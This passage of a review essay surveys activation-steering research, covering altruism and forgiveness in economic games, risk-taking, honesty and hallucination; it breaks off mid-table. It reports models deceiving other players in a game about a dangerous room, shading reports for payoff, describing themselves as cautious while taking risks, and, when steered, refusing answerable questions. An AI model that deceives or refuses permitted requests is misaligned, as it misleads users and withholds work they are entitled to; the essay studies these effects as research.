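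The way Zeng and colleagues calculate gain makes these explanations hard to tell apart. They use only the largest coefficient, so a trait that rose at a coefficient of 1 and collapsed by 2.5 would appear to have failed. They also average over layers, although steering most often worked best at layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b. The gains therefore understate what a well-chosen layer and coefficient could achieve. The exact cut-offs matter less. Moving the baseline cut-off to 65 or 75 changed no labels, and moving the gain cut-off to 5 or 15 changed at most ten labels per model.

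Zeng and colleagues also steered Qwen3-8B towards two generic traits at once, for all 171 possible pairs. In 64 pairs both traits stayed strong, in 67 one trait dominated, and in 40 both scored more than 20 points below the best they reached when steered alone. All 40 of those pairs combined two steerable traits, such as evil and sarcasm, and none included a natural trait. This fits the idea that natural traits need little steering, but it does not show how strong a natural trait would stay if the model were steered away from it.

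How much room a trait has to rise also depends on how researchers measure it. For the agentic questions, a model describes how it would proceed, so it can score well by describing a sensible plan. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) instead counted a different model's tool calls. Before steering, 78% of the calls were questions to the user and none ran code. With a vector for autonomy, 5% were questions and 48% ran code.

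The same experiments show that a gain in a trait may not be specific to it. All five vectors mainly made the model more autonomous and less deferential, whichever trait they were meant to change. The vectors for persistence and for judging risk changed autonomy more than they changed their own targets. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) also found overlap among five major personality traits, whose directions lie largely in a shared space with few dimensions.

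### Honesty and steering in both directions

Of the 53 traits, the closest to honesty was a clinician's trustworthiness, which Zeng and colleagues define partly as being honest and not making things up. Steering raised it by only 0.11 points in Qwen3-8B, but the model already showed this trait naturally, and the questions gave it little reason to deceive anyone. In one, a patient asks whether anxiety could be damaging their heart. The result therefore applies to ordinary conversation and doesn't show whether steering would make a model more honest under pressure to lie.

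The scores for good traits are also in some doubt. Zeng and colleagues checked their judge against a second one, GPT-4.1-mini, on evil, hallucination and sycophancy, and found similar patterns. The check included no good traits, so it does not show whether the judge can tell a fairly trustworthy answer from a very trustworthy one.

More importantly, Zeng and colleagues did not systematically test negative coefficients or compare their vectors with random ones, so their survey cannot be used to test the asymmetry.

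Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, tried to make a model for use in therapy warm without being sycophantic. Subtracting a sycophancy vector lowered sycophancy from 85 to 46, which is 46% of the possible fall. Adding a warmth vector raised warmth only from 61.5 to 66, which is 12% of the possible rise. Removal was thus more effective even after correcting for how far each score could move, though each direction was tested on a different trait.

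Subtracting the sycophancy vector also cut warmth to 26.5, leaving it far more room to rise. But when Ogasawara and colleagues added the warmth vector too, warmth reached only 30. A method designed to stop the two vectors from interfering raised it to 42 or 43, still below its original level. This is some of the best evidence for the asymmetry in these surveys, but it is limited because it compares removing one trait with installing another. The warmth vector may have been weaker than the sycophancy vector. Adding sycophancy and subtracting warmth would help show how much of the difference comes from the trait and how much from whether it is added or subtracted.

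Steering strength complicates such comparisons, because a vector's useful range can differ between addition and subtraction. For a vector that controls power-seeking, the effect of subtraction levelled off at a coefficient of about −0.6, while that of addition peaked at about 0.5 and then declined. Comparing −1 with +1 would therefore understate the largest effect addition can have. Ogasawara and colleagues avoid this by finding each vector's useful range first. They also tried setting each activation's projection to a chosen value instead of adding a fixed amount, and the two methods worked about equally well.

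Testing a wider range of steering strengths can make steering look much more capable. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, steered 14 models towards and away from the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They kept increasing the strength until the text stopped being fluent, then chose the best setting. On open-ended questions about what the model would do in a given situation, steering beat an established prompting method in 11 of the 14 models, by 3.6% to 16.4%. Combining the two methods did best in 13. Most of these traits are desirable, so steering can bring out good traits as well as bad ones.

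In preliminary work, Blas and colleagues made vectors for a personality model that includes "honesty-humility", but they compared the steering methods only on the Big Five, so the main comparison again left out honesty. Combining a prompt and a vector helps only if both push the trait in the same direction. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that explicit personality cues in a prompt consistently overrode steering vectors. The same conflict would arise if an honesty vector were applied to a model that had been told to lie.

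### Fifty behaviours and the separation of examples

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, an earlier version of *What Can We Actually Steer?*, compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They built each vector from 200 examples, added it at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20, and had GPT-4.1 score the answers. Here are the average scores for four of their five categories:

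| Category | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering did slightly better than prompting on personality and misaligned behaviour, and much worse on characters and public figures. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can change a model's dispositions but cannot supply the facts needed to play someone like Marie Curie. If they are right, steering should improve a model's honesty more easily than its accuracy.

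The results do not show how much steering raised each trait, because the comparison is with prompting, not with the model's default behaviour. Llama may already have been agreeable and conscientious. Still, personality traits scored higher than misaligned behaviour, the opposite of what one would expect if steering could raise only bad traits.

As the steering coefficient increased, trait scores generally rose and then fell, while coherence and relevance declined throughout. Average coherence across all trials was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Formatting habits were a partial exception, as some benefited from stronger steering. Larger sets of examples also helped. For a vegan persona, they allowed stronger steering before quality collapsed.

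It would be useful to know in advance which vectors will work. Bas and Novak tested whether a larger separation between the positive and negative examples led to higher trait scores after steering. They found almost no relationship, with a correlation of −0.045 (0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one). However, it is unclear exactly what they measured, because they describe the separation in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in trait scores.

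Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found a strong relationship using a different measure. They divided the squared length of the steering vector by the spread of the examples:

signal-to-noise ratio = ‖v‖² / (spread with the trait + spread without it)

Each spread is roughly the average squared distance of a group's activations from their mean. In the earlier two-dimensional example, v = (3, 4) has a squared length of 25, and each activation lies at a squared distance of 2 from its group's mean, so the ratio is 25/(2 + 2) = 6.25. If the activations lay twice as far from their means, each spread would be 8 and the ratio would fall to about 1.6, though v would not change. A long vector can therefore come from two groups that overlap heavily.

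Across 38 sets of examples and six models, this ratio correlated with how well steering worked (0.76). On five sets of true and false statements, the correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.86 depending on the model.

These findings may not contradict those of Bas and Novak, because the two studies measured different outcomes. Bas and Novak used the final trait score, so a trait that starts at 90 and stays there counts as a success. Bhattarai and Alhanai measured how much the model's preference between two answers changed as the coefficient increased, so the same trait would count as a failure. Their measure is better for testing whether a vector has an effect. But it covers only multiple-choice answers, and a model may choose an honest answer from a list more readily than it would volunteer one.

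*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that steering raised the average preference for the intended answer in multiple-choice tests, but 29% to 43% of individual cases moved in the opposite direction, depending on the prompts used to build the vector. For the six least steerable behaviours, about half of cases did. An honesty vector that works on average could therefore still make many answers less honest.

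### Writing styles in unfamiliar tasks

A trait should count as installed only if it also holds in situations unlike those used to build its vector. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested this with 36 writing-style vectors in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They built the vectors from answers to short questions, such as how to improve at public speaking. For each vector, they chose the layer and coefficient that gave the strongest style while keeping coherence at 75 or more out of 100 where possible.

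On those short questions, bullet points, step-by-step structure, and formal and informal tone were among the easiest styles to produce in both models. Rhyme, screenplay format and third-person narration were among the hardest. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for styles that are common in model output and affect the whole text. Rhyme is harder because it matters mainly at the ends of lines, whereas a steering vector affects every word.

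Subbiah and colleagues then used the same vectors while the models summarised documents and wrote emails. Many styles became much weaker, especially in summaries. Second-person narration and the use of headers transferred poorly in both models, though the style of a tweet became stronger. Some of the change may come from the scoring, since they used a different judge and scale for the new tasks. The experiment only added styles, so it does not test whether suppressing a style would transfer better.

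Combining vectors weakened them further. Using two vectors at once lowered the average style score by 16 to 40 points compared with using each alone, depending on the model and the method of combining them. With four, most methods left little or no sign of the intended styles. A developer who wants a model to be honest, warm and concise therefore cannot safely assume that three vectors that work individually will work together.

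### Coherence when steering towards common and uncommon behaviour

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser" (chronically helpless). Strong enough steering reduced coherence in both directions, but coherence fell sooner and more steeply when they amplified a persona than when they steered towards neutral behaviour. Wolf and colleagues' theorem about side effects does not predict this difference, because it treats adding and subtracting a vector alike.

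The pattern held for all six personas in both models, including humour and passion, which are not bad traits. This suggests that the damage depends on how unusual the behaviour is for the model rather than on whether it is undesirable. If so, steering should do less damage when it returns a lying model to its usual honesty than when it makes a model do something it rarely does, such as volunteer its own mistakes. Izawa and colleagues did not test honesty, so this is still a prediction.

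Scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at steering strengths where the model's text had become incoherent. Researchers who check only exam scores could therefore conclude that a vector has installed a trait safely when the model can no longer hold a sensible conversation.

Some of this damage comes from where researchers add the vector. The usual method changes the whole activation, which also carries a lot of information unrelated to the persona. Izawa and colleagues found three attention heads in each model that contributed heavily to all six personas, and steered only those. With coherence kept at 80 or more, steering Qwen2.5-7B could reach an average humour score of 17.8 with the usual method and 60.7 with the three heads. A survey using only the usual method would have made humour look much harder to install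 than it was.

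## Games and risk tasks that test whether a steered model acts on the trait

Most of the surveys scored a trait by having a judge model read what the steered model wrote. This works for humour or hyperbole, which exist only in the text, but less well for altruism, because a model can write warmly about generosity and then keep the money. The score is more likely to mislead when the steering vector came from answers that the same judge had rated highly, because steering then makes the text resemble those answers whether or not it changes the model's decision.

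A game with a numerical choice provides a second measurement, which researchers can compare with the judge's rating of the same response. In the Dictator Game, a player receives $100 and decides how much to give an anonymous second player, who has no say. The measurement is the size of the gift, and a purely selfish player gives nothing.

### Altruism in six games

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, derived an altruism vector for the small open model Qwen 2.5-7B. They used another model to write 50 moral dilemmas about matters such as charity and helping colleagues. Qwen answered each dilemma under five instructions that favoured other people's welfare and five that favoured self-interest. GPT-4.1-mini rated the answers for altruism, and Sun and Zhang kept only the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 out of 100 and the selfish one scored below 50. They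 computed the vector as the difference between the two groups' mean activations at layer 20.

Qwen played six games with this vector added at coefficients from −5 to 5. In the Ultimatum Game, the second player can reject the first player's offer, leaving both with nothing. In the Trust Game, whatever the first player sends triples in value, and the second player decides how much to return. In the Apology Game, the first player has already cost the second $100 and chooses how much to pay in compensation. The games also included the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about overfishing a shared lake.

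Positive steering changed what Qwen did as well as what it wrote. Its average gift in the Dictator Game rose from $15 without steering to $55 at a coefficient of 3. It also offered more in the Ultimatum and Apology Games and cooperated more often in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The reasons it gave in the Dictator Game changed too. The word "kind" appeared 0.02 times per response without steering and 1.1 times at a coefficient of 3, while "utility" appeared 1.5 times per response at −3 and almost never at 3.

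Negative steering had a much smaller effect. Qwen's choices became slightly more selfish as the coefficient fell to −2, but below −2 its offers in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games rose again.

Here, a good trait was easier to add than to subtract, the opposite of the supposed asymmetry. Much of this is due to headroom, because a gift of $15 can fall by only $15 but can rise by $85. The $40 increase was 47% of the possible rise. But headroom does not explain why strong negative steering made Qwen more generous. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may have its own direction rather than being the reverse of altruism.

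The larger gifts could also result from damage to the model. At large coefficients of either sign, Qwen's choices sometimes contradicted its stated reasoning, and it occasionally switched between English and Chinese. Amounts picked at random between $0 and $100 average $50, so random choices alone would raise the average gift if it started at $15. In the Ultimatum Game, a larger offer can also be selfish, because a low one risks rejection.

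Confusion could also explain some of the increase under positive steering, and Sun and Zhang did not compare their vector with random ones. But confusion probably does not explain all of it, because random choices would not push the average above $50 or fill the explanations with talk of kindness.

### A model that starts out generous

If headroom matters this much, a model that already gives freely should show the opposite pattern. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B gave away 46.4% of its money in the Dictator Game when the prompt assigned it no character. Calling it "a generous decision maker" raised this only to 49.1%, while calling it "a selfish decision maker" lowered it to 22.1%. The generous prompt could in principle have raised giving to 100%, so headroom explains the small gain only if an equal split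 is the practical ceiling. That seems plausible, because positive steering also moved the model's gifts towards an equal split.

Zhang and colleagues built a steering vector from the contrast between these two prompts and applied it in other games. In the Trust Game, Llama invested 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with the vector added and 2.8% with it subtracted. Adding the vector changed investment by about twice as many percentage points, but subtracting it produced 83% of the largest possible decrease, while adding it produced only 32% of the largest possible increase. Altruism can therefore respond to steering in both directions, and the weak negative effects in Qwen may be due to that model or its vector.

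A steering vector might also increase the amount a model gives by making it more likely to output larger numbers. Zhang and colleagues tested this with three short arithmetic puzzles, which need numerical answers but don't involve anyone else's welfare. Steering hardly changed the answers.

### Sounding forgiving and acting forgiving

In the Apology Game, Qwen's altruism rating tripled as the steering coefficient rose from 0 to 5, but its offer rose by only half. Sun and Zhang take this as a sign that the model's rhetoric changed more than its behaviour. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the two measures may start at different points on their scales and so have different room to rise. For example, an offer that starts at $60 cannot double when the maximum is $100, even if a rating that starts at 30 can triple.

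The results for forgiveness are harder to dismiss. Sun and Zhang built a forgiveness vector by the same method and tested it in eight situations, with coefficients between −3 and 3. Positive steering raised the judge's forgiveness rating in all eight. But Qwen's choices became less forgiving as the coefficient increased in three games: the Trust Game, one about punishment, and one about choosing a partner.

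In the Trust Game, the second player had previously kept everything. Without steering, Qwen tended to sympathise with that player's difficulties and mention what it might gain by investing. With strong positive steering, it wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent a cautious sum of around $30. The judge rated this language as highly forgiving even though Qwen sent less money.

One explanation is that the vector may partly represent how people give advice about broken trust, since many of the instructions behind its examples asked Qwen to encourage or advocate forgiveness. Such advice often includes rebuilding trust slowly.

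The choices are also imperfect measures of forgiveness. In the partner game, one candidate had treated other players fairly eight times out of ten and the other only twice. Neither had wronged Qwen, so choosing the more reliable one may show prudence rather than a lack of forgiveness. The punishment game is a clearer test, because paying to punish someone is hard to describe as forgiveness. The second player has taken $15 too much from a shared pool, and Qwen can pay $5 to make that player lose $15.

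These results all come from one small model, Qwen. GPT-4.1-mini selected the examples, rated the responses and extracted the choices. Its involvement matters more for the ratings than for the dollar amounts, because a stated sum leaves little to interpret. Qwen made single decisions about imaginary money. Some prompts described earlier rounds, but Qwen never played a long series of games in which its choices had later consequences and reputation would matter.

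### Risk-taking in questionnaires and tasks

*The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models' self-reported personality traits did not consistently predict their behaviour in tasks. But questionnaires and tasks use different prompts, which might put the model in different states. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* by applying the same steering vector in both settings.

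The tests used two risk tasks and two questionnaires on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5-7B. In the first task, the model sees how many of 32 face-down cards would cause a loss and states how many it would turn over. In the second, it decides how many times to pump a balloon, where each pump earns more but may burst the balloon. One questionnaire covers the Big Five personality traits and has no questions about risk. In the other, the model states how likely it would be to gamble, invest speculatively or do other risky things.

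The nine ways of building a vector fall into four families:

- **Task instructions** tell the model to take or avoid risks in a particular task, for example by turning over as many cards as possible.
- **Own choices** use no description at all. They compare the model's activations on card layouts or balloons where it would take more risk with those where it would take less.
- **Risk descriptions** portray a person who seeks or avoids risk, without mentioning the task.
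- **Big Five profiles** describe the broader personality that psychologists associate with risk-taking.

Kocielnik and colleagues steered in both directions and measured the difference between the two results. They divided this difference by the spread of the differences that random vectors produced, and counted an effect as clear when the ratio exceeded about 3.5. The table gives the typical effects as these ratios.

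| Source of the vector | Effect on choices | Clear effects on choices | Effect on self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 11 of 16 tests | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
| Own choices | 42.1 | 16 of 16 | 1.8 |
| Risk descriptions | 0.7 | 0 of 24 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 0 of 16 | 8.9 |

Steering vectors derived from descriptions of a person changed what the models said about themselves in 31 of 40 tests, but did not clearly change their choices in any test. Stronger steering did not bring their choices into line with what they said. At higher strengths, three of these "risk-taking" vectors made Qwen more cautious in the card task.

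Vectors from the models' own choices had the reverse effect, but they did not install a general willingness to take risks. A vector from one task kept only 7% of its effect on the other. Task instructions seemed to change both choices and self-description, but only 32% of their effect on choices remained after Kocielnik and colleagues removed directions for superficial cues, such as an instruction to pick a large number. Vectors from the models' own choices kept 74% of their effect after the same step.

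The trait descriptions also did little to change behaviour when used as ordinary instructions. When Kocielnik and colleagues put the same texts in the system prompt, the models changed much more than under moderate steering, but behaviour accounted for only about 15% of the combined change. Instructions about what to do in the task changed the models' choices more reliably, with behaviour accounting for about half of the combined change.

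Kocielnik and colleagues combined a vector that changed a model's choices with one that changed how it described itself. When they reversed the second vector, choices and self-descriptions moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. A model could therefore describe itself as more cautious while taking more risk.

These findings seem to conflict with the large increase in Qwen's gifts, since Sun and Zhang's altruism vector also came from general dilemmas and not from the games. The results may differ because Sun and Zhang let Qwen write a decision with a justification, so steering could influence the choice through the reasoning, while Kocielnik and colleagues read the probabilities of possible answers before the model had written anything. Kocielnik and colleagues also tested the method closest to Sun and Zhang's at only one strength. Steering may also affect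 altruism differently from risk-taking.

The balloon results deserve less weight than the card results because the models gave only about 4% of their probability to valid answers in the balloon task. Each effect combines positive and negative steering, so the study cannot show whether risk-taking was easier to increase or to reduce.

### Measuring honesty by what a model does

A questionnaire that asks a model whether it is honest would be a poor test of an honesty vector, because steering might change the model's answers without changing how often it lies. There is some evidence that self-reports are more informative about honesty than about other traits. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han et al., 2026) compared self-reports with behaviour in 11 models. For honesty, measured by how models reported confidence in their own answers, the correlation was 0.67 within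 a conversation and 0.53 across separate ones. For sycophancy, it was 0.47 within a conversation and about zero across separate ones. But a model that reports its confidence well may still lie, and a correlation found in unsteered models may not hold after steering.

Honesty also differs from altruism because the behaviour is usually a statement, such as telling a user about a mistake, whereas a gift is separate from the words around it. A judge can therefore assess honesty from text if it has the facts to check the text against. Without those facts, it can assess only how candid the model sounds.

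Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, showed models a number between 0 and 1 and had them send a message about it to a receiver. The receiver wanted to guess the number, while the model earned most if the guess was too high by a set amount, called the bias. The models usually reported the true number plus the bias, so with a true value of 0.50 and a bias of 0.12, they would typically report 0.62. An instruction stressing honest communication made almost no difference compared with one to maximise the payoff.

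How dishonest the messages are depends on the measure. The stated numbers are false, but a receiver who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the true number, so the messages score highly for the information they convey. Some models may also have treated the message as a request for a particular guess rather than a claim about the number.

*Four Bridges* tests honesty in a game that records the facts and makes honesty a disadvantage. Four players choose among four rooms. In one, the "death room", players lose points. The others contain food, which is worth most to a player who has a room alone. Only one player knows which room is dangerous. Three judges label that player's messages without knowing the facts, and a fixed rule then compares the labels with the game's records. Silence that leaves others at risk counts as deception.

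When Qwen3.6-27B was the informed player, deception occurred in 86% of runs without steering. Adding the honesty vector from Herbster and colleagues lowered this to 67%, 35%, 4% and 0% as its strength increased. At the highest strength, Qwen behaved honestly throughout in 92% of runs. The share of runs in which another player entered the death room fell from 92% to zero. The same vector also reduced lying in the game *Among Us*.

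Qwen did worse in the game when steered towards honesty. It had a food room to itself in 80% of runs without steering but only 27% at the highest strength. The vector therefore changed more than Qwen's tone, and disruption alone would be unlikely to make a model identify the right room. The setting may partly explain the drop, since the other players responded faster and could claim a safe room before Qwen did. The experiment covered one model in one game, with 49 runs at each strength and no random vectors for comparison.

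## Experiments on reducing hallucination

A hallucinating model can give fewer wrong answers either by recalling facts that it holds but would otherwise have missed, or by declining to answer. It matters which of these an experiment achieves, because recall adds correct answers while declining mainly removes wrong ones. Declining only when the model doesn't know the answer is also a good trait, but a model can avoid all errors by declining every question.

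### Answering better and declining more

A hypothetical model faces 100 questions and knows the answers to 60. Before steering, it never declines to answer. The table shows what might happen if one vector made it more willing to decline and another made it better at retrieving what it knows.

| Outcome | Before steering | Steered to decline | Steered to retrieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, answered correctly | 54 | 45 | 59 |
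| Known, answered wrongly | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Known, declined | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Not known, answered wrongly | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Not known, declined | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| All errors | 46 | 13 | 41 |

Steering towards declining to answer removes 33 errors but loses nine correct answers, while steering towards retrieval removes only five errors and loses no correct answers. Which vector is better therefore depends on whether one counts errors or correct answers.

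Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, separate the two effects with a formula. If a model answers a share c of the questions, the share of those answers that are wrong is

r = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c)·G_dis

Here r₀ is the error rate when the model answers everything. G_ans is the number of wrong answers that became right, minus the number of right ones that became wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of declined questions that the model would have got wrong. In the example, steering the model to decline leaves 58 questions answered and 42 declined. The model would have got 33 of those 42 wrong, so G_dis is 79% and r is 22%. If it had declined 42 questions at random, G_dis would have been 46%, but the number of errors would still have fallen from 46 to about 27. A fall in hallucinations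 is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned when to decline.

*Alignment for Honesty* (2024), an earlier paper on training models to admit ignorance, introduced two measures for the same problem. Over-conservativeness is the share of previously correct answers that the model now declines to give, here 9 of 54, or 17%. Prudence is the share of questions the model declines among those it could not answer correctly before or after the change, here 33 of 46, or 72%. The paper's honesty score averages prudence with 100% minus over-conservativeness, giving 78%. A model that always declines or never declines scores 50%.

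Despite its name, this score doesn't measure lying, and neither does a count of errors or lost answers. Inventions, sincere mistakes and lies all count equally as errors. When the steered model replies "I don't know" to one of the nine questions it used to answer correctly, that reply may be untrue, but it isn't counted as an error. Detecting a lie requires comparing the model's reply with its neutral answers, as in Ren and colleagues' benchmark.

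### Steering on TruthfulQA

Much of the early work on steering for truth used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. *DISCO* (2025), a paper on steering methods, gives the example of asking which company makes the objectively best razor. Models often answer "Gillette", probably because of advertising slogans in their training data, although no razor is objectively the best.

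Inference-time intervention shifts the activations of selected attention heads, and it roughly doubled Alpaca's rate of truthful answers. A slightly later method, contrastive activation addition, adds the usual difference of means to the whole activation at a layer. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) reports that contrastive activation addition did better on multiple-choice questions. It also criticises inference-time intervention for steering every answer with the same strength, which can turn correct answers into wrong ones. The paper's own method adjusts the strength case by case, with the aim of leaving correct answers unchanged.

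A model that replies "I have no comment" to every question never states a falsehood, so researchers measure how often answers are informative as well as how often they are truthful, and multiply the two rates. A model that is truthful 90% of the time and informative 60% of the time scores 54%, while one at 75% and 95% scores 71%.

*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) improved Llama-3-8B's score on this combined measure by about 17%, with more than 96% of answers still informative. The method treats the model's layers as approximately linear and uses that approximation to calculate the change to the activations. Simply adding a vector improved the score by 13%, but made more of the answers irrelevant, unhelpful or garbled. *LinEAS* (2025), which learns from examples how to change the activations, raised accuracy on the multiple-choice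 version by up to almost 5% on one measure and 7% on another.

These gains are real, but the test suits steering unusually well. The model's training data usually contains both the misconception and the correct account, so a vector only has to make the model favour the correct one. Since most of the questions invite a false belief, a vector that made a model generally more sceptical would also score well. *LinEAS* trained its steering on some of the benchmark's questions and tested it on others, so its result shows that the effect carries over to new questions of the same kind. It doesn't show that the effect carries over to a question about an obscure footballer, where the model has no knowledge to retrieve.

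### Features that mark known and unknown names

For such questions, a model would need some internal sign that it lacks the answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found one in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to break the activation at the end of each name into features, and looked for features active on only one of the two groups.

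Some features separated known from unknown names across all four subjects. One was active on "LeBron James" and *12 Angry Men*, and another on the invented player "Wilson Brown" and the invented film *20 Angry Men*. When Ferrando and colleagues added the "unknown" feature's direction, the 2-billion-parameter chat model declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Adding this direction also made it decline to answer about a well-known basketball player. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, though in one case it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown. Changing the weights so that no layer could write along the "unknown" direction reduced refusals much more.

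Besides making the model cautious, the "unknown" feature may interfere with its recall, which may be part of the reason a steered model declines to answer. Ferrando and colleagues found that the feature weakened attention heads that normally carry facts from a name to the place where the model writes its answer.

The pushes were also very large, about twice the length of the activation. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tested whether the features have the same effect at the values they take on ordinary text. Che and Li paired a question about a known name with a similar one about an unknown name, then copied the feature's value from one into the other. They call copying the "unknown" value into the known question installation, and the reverse removal. Suppose a model declines 20% of questions about known names and 70% of those about unknown names. If installation raised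 refusals on the known questions to 30%, the feature would account for 10 of the 50 percentage points, or 20% of the gap.

Setting the published features to ordinary values reproduced only a small fraction of the difference in refusals. Refusals increased only when Che and Li pushed the "unknown" feature beyond its natural range. So the feature can force a refusal, but it seems to have little influence on whether the model normally refuses.

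Che and Li also tried ordinary difference-of-means directions between known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, installation was strong and removal was weak, while in Gemma 2 2B, installation was weak and removal was stronger. This is one of the few tests to compare installing and removing the same behaviour with the same kind of edit. The results count against any general rule that removal is easier, although they concern declining to answer rather than honesty.

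### Neurons associated with hallucination

Another approach is to look for the parts of a model that are active when it invents something. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked at neurons, the individual units inside a model's layers. They asked models each trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without ever declining. They measured how much each neuron contributed while the model wrote the key words of its answer, then trained a classifier to predict hallucination from as few neurons as possible.

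A classifier could detect hallucinations using fewer than one in a thousand of a model's neurons. In Llama-3.3-70B, it correctly classified 82.7% of answers to trivia questions, compared with 68.4% for a classifier that used the same number of random neurons. On questions about things that don't exist, such as who manufactures an invented medicine, the figures were 96.7% and 69.6%. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B was an exception: on these questions, its classifier scored below the one that used random neurons.

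Gao and colleagues then multiplied these neurons' activations by factors from 0 (which silences them) to 3. Larger factors generally made six models more likely to accept false premises in questions, such as that cats have feathers, go along with misleading text, give in to users who disputed correct answers, and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues attribute these behaviours to over-compliance, a tendency to give people what they seem to want at the expense of truth or safety. On this account, a model invents an answer because the user seems to want one.

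If that is right, silencing the neurons should reduce hallucination by making the model more willing to resist. But Gao and colleagues concede that turning the neurons up or down is not enough to control hallucination while keeping the model useful. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) re-tested the approach in Gemma 3 4B. Similar neurons again predicted hallucination, but silencing them lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%. Silencing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so less than half of the drop was specific to the chosen neurons.

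That study counted a refusal as a wrong answer, so the drop could mean that the model refused more often, recalled less, or both. The result does rule out a large gain from better retrieval. Cavus and colleagues also found that 19 of the 22 neurons they identified in Gemma were strongly correlated with neurons outside the set. Many different sets would therefore predict hallucination about as well, and silencing one set may leave much of the mechanism intact.

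### Prompting and steering a model to admit ignorance

The simplest way to get a model to admit ignorance is to tell it to. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) gave Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B passages with questions, some of which the passage did not answer. One prompt contained only the passage and the question, and another also told the model to say when a question was unanswerable. Even with this instruction, the models identified fewer of the unanswerable questions than a simple method that read their activations.

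Lavi and colleagues got that reading by projecting each question onto the difference of means between unanswerable and answerable questions. On the same kind of passage they had used to build the direction, the method identified 83.6% of unanswerable questions in Llama and 81.9% in Gemma. The models therefore had usable information about which questions they could not answer, but often answered them anyway.

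Adding the direction to the activations was much less selective. At a high enough strength, it made the model decline to answer about 96% of the time, whether or not the passage contained the answer.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, built an abstention vector from closely matched questions, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote an invented novel. In Qwen3-4B, this vector had a considerably stronger effect than one built from unrelated sets of questions, and random vectors had no effect. As in earlier work, however, adding the vector could raise refusals on answerable questions as well as unanswerable ones.

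Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, extracted a direction common to three kinds of unanswerable question: those with missing evidence, those with false premises and unsolvable mathematics problems. When they added this direction to three models' activations, the models declined 88% to 93% of the ordinary trivia questions that each had attempted before steering.

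Some of these refusals contained new errors. When Lim and colleagues asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, the steered Llama 3.1 replied that there was no record of any such person. The steered Qwen 3.5 replied that the question rested on a false premise and that no such person existed. The answer is Cleopatra, so a vector meant to make the models say when they don't know an answer led them to make false statements instead. A test that counts any rejection of a question as caution would miss these errors.

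*Dr. No* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, found that instructing a model to decline when appropriate greatly improved results on unanswerable questions, but accuracy on answerable ones collapsed. The paper proposes steering internal features related to declining as a more selective alternative. The evidence doesn't show that either prompting or steering is better in general, because error rates alone aren't a fair comparison when the model answers a different share of questions under each method.

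Steering works better when its strength depends on how unsure the model is. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) distinguished the doubt a model expresses from the uncertainty it has. They measured the uncertainty by sampling several answers to a question and grouping those with the same meaning. Answers spread over many groups indicated high uncertainty. They then found a direction that controls how doubtful the wording is, and steered along it to bring the expressed doubt closer to the measured uncertainty. The table gives average results on three sets of factual questions, as percentages of all questions.

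| Outcome | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after | Mistral-7B before | Mistral-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
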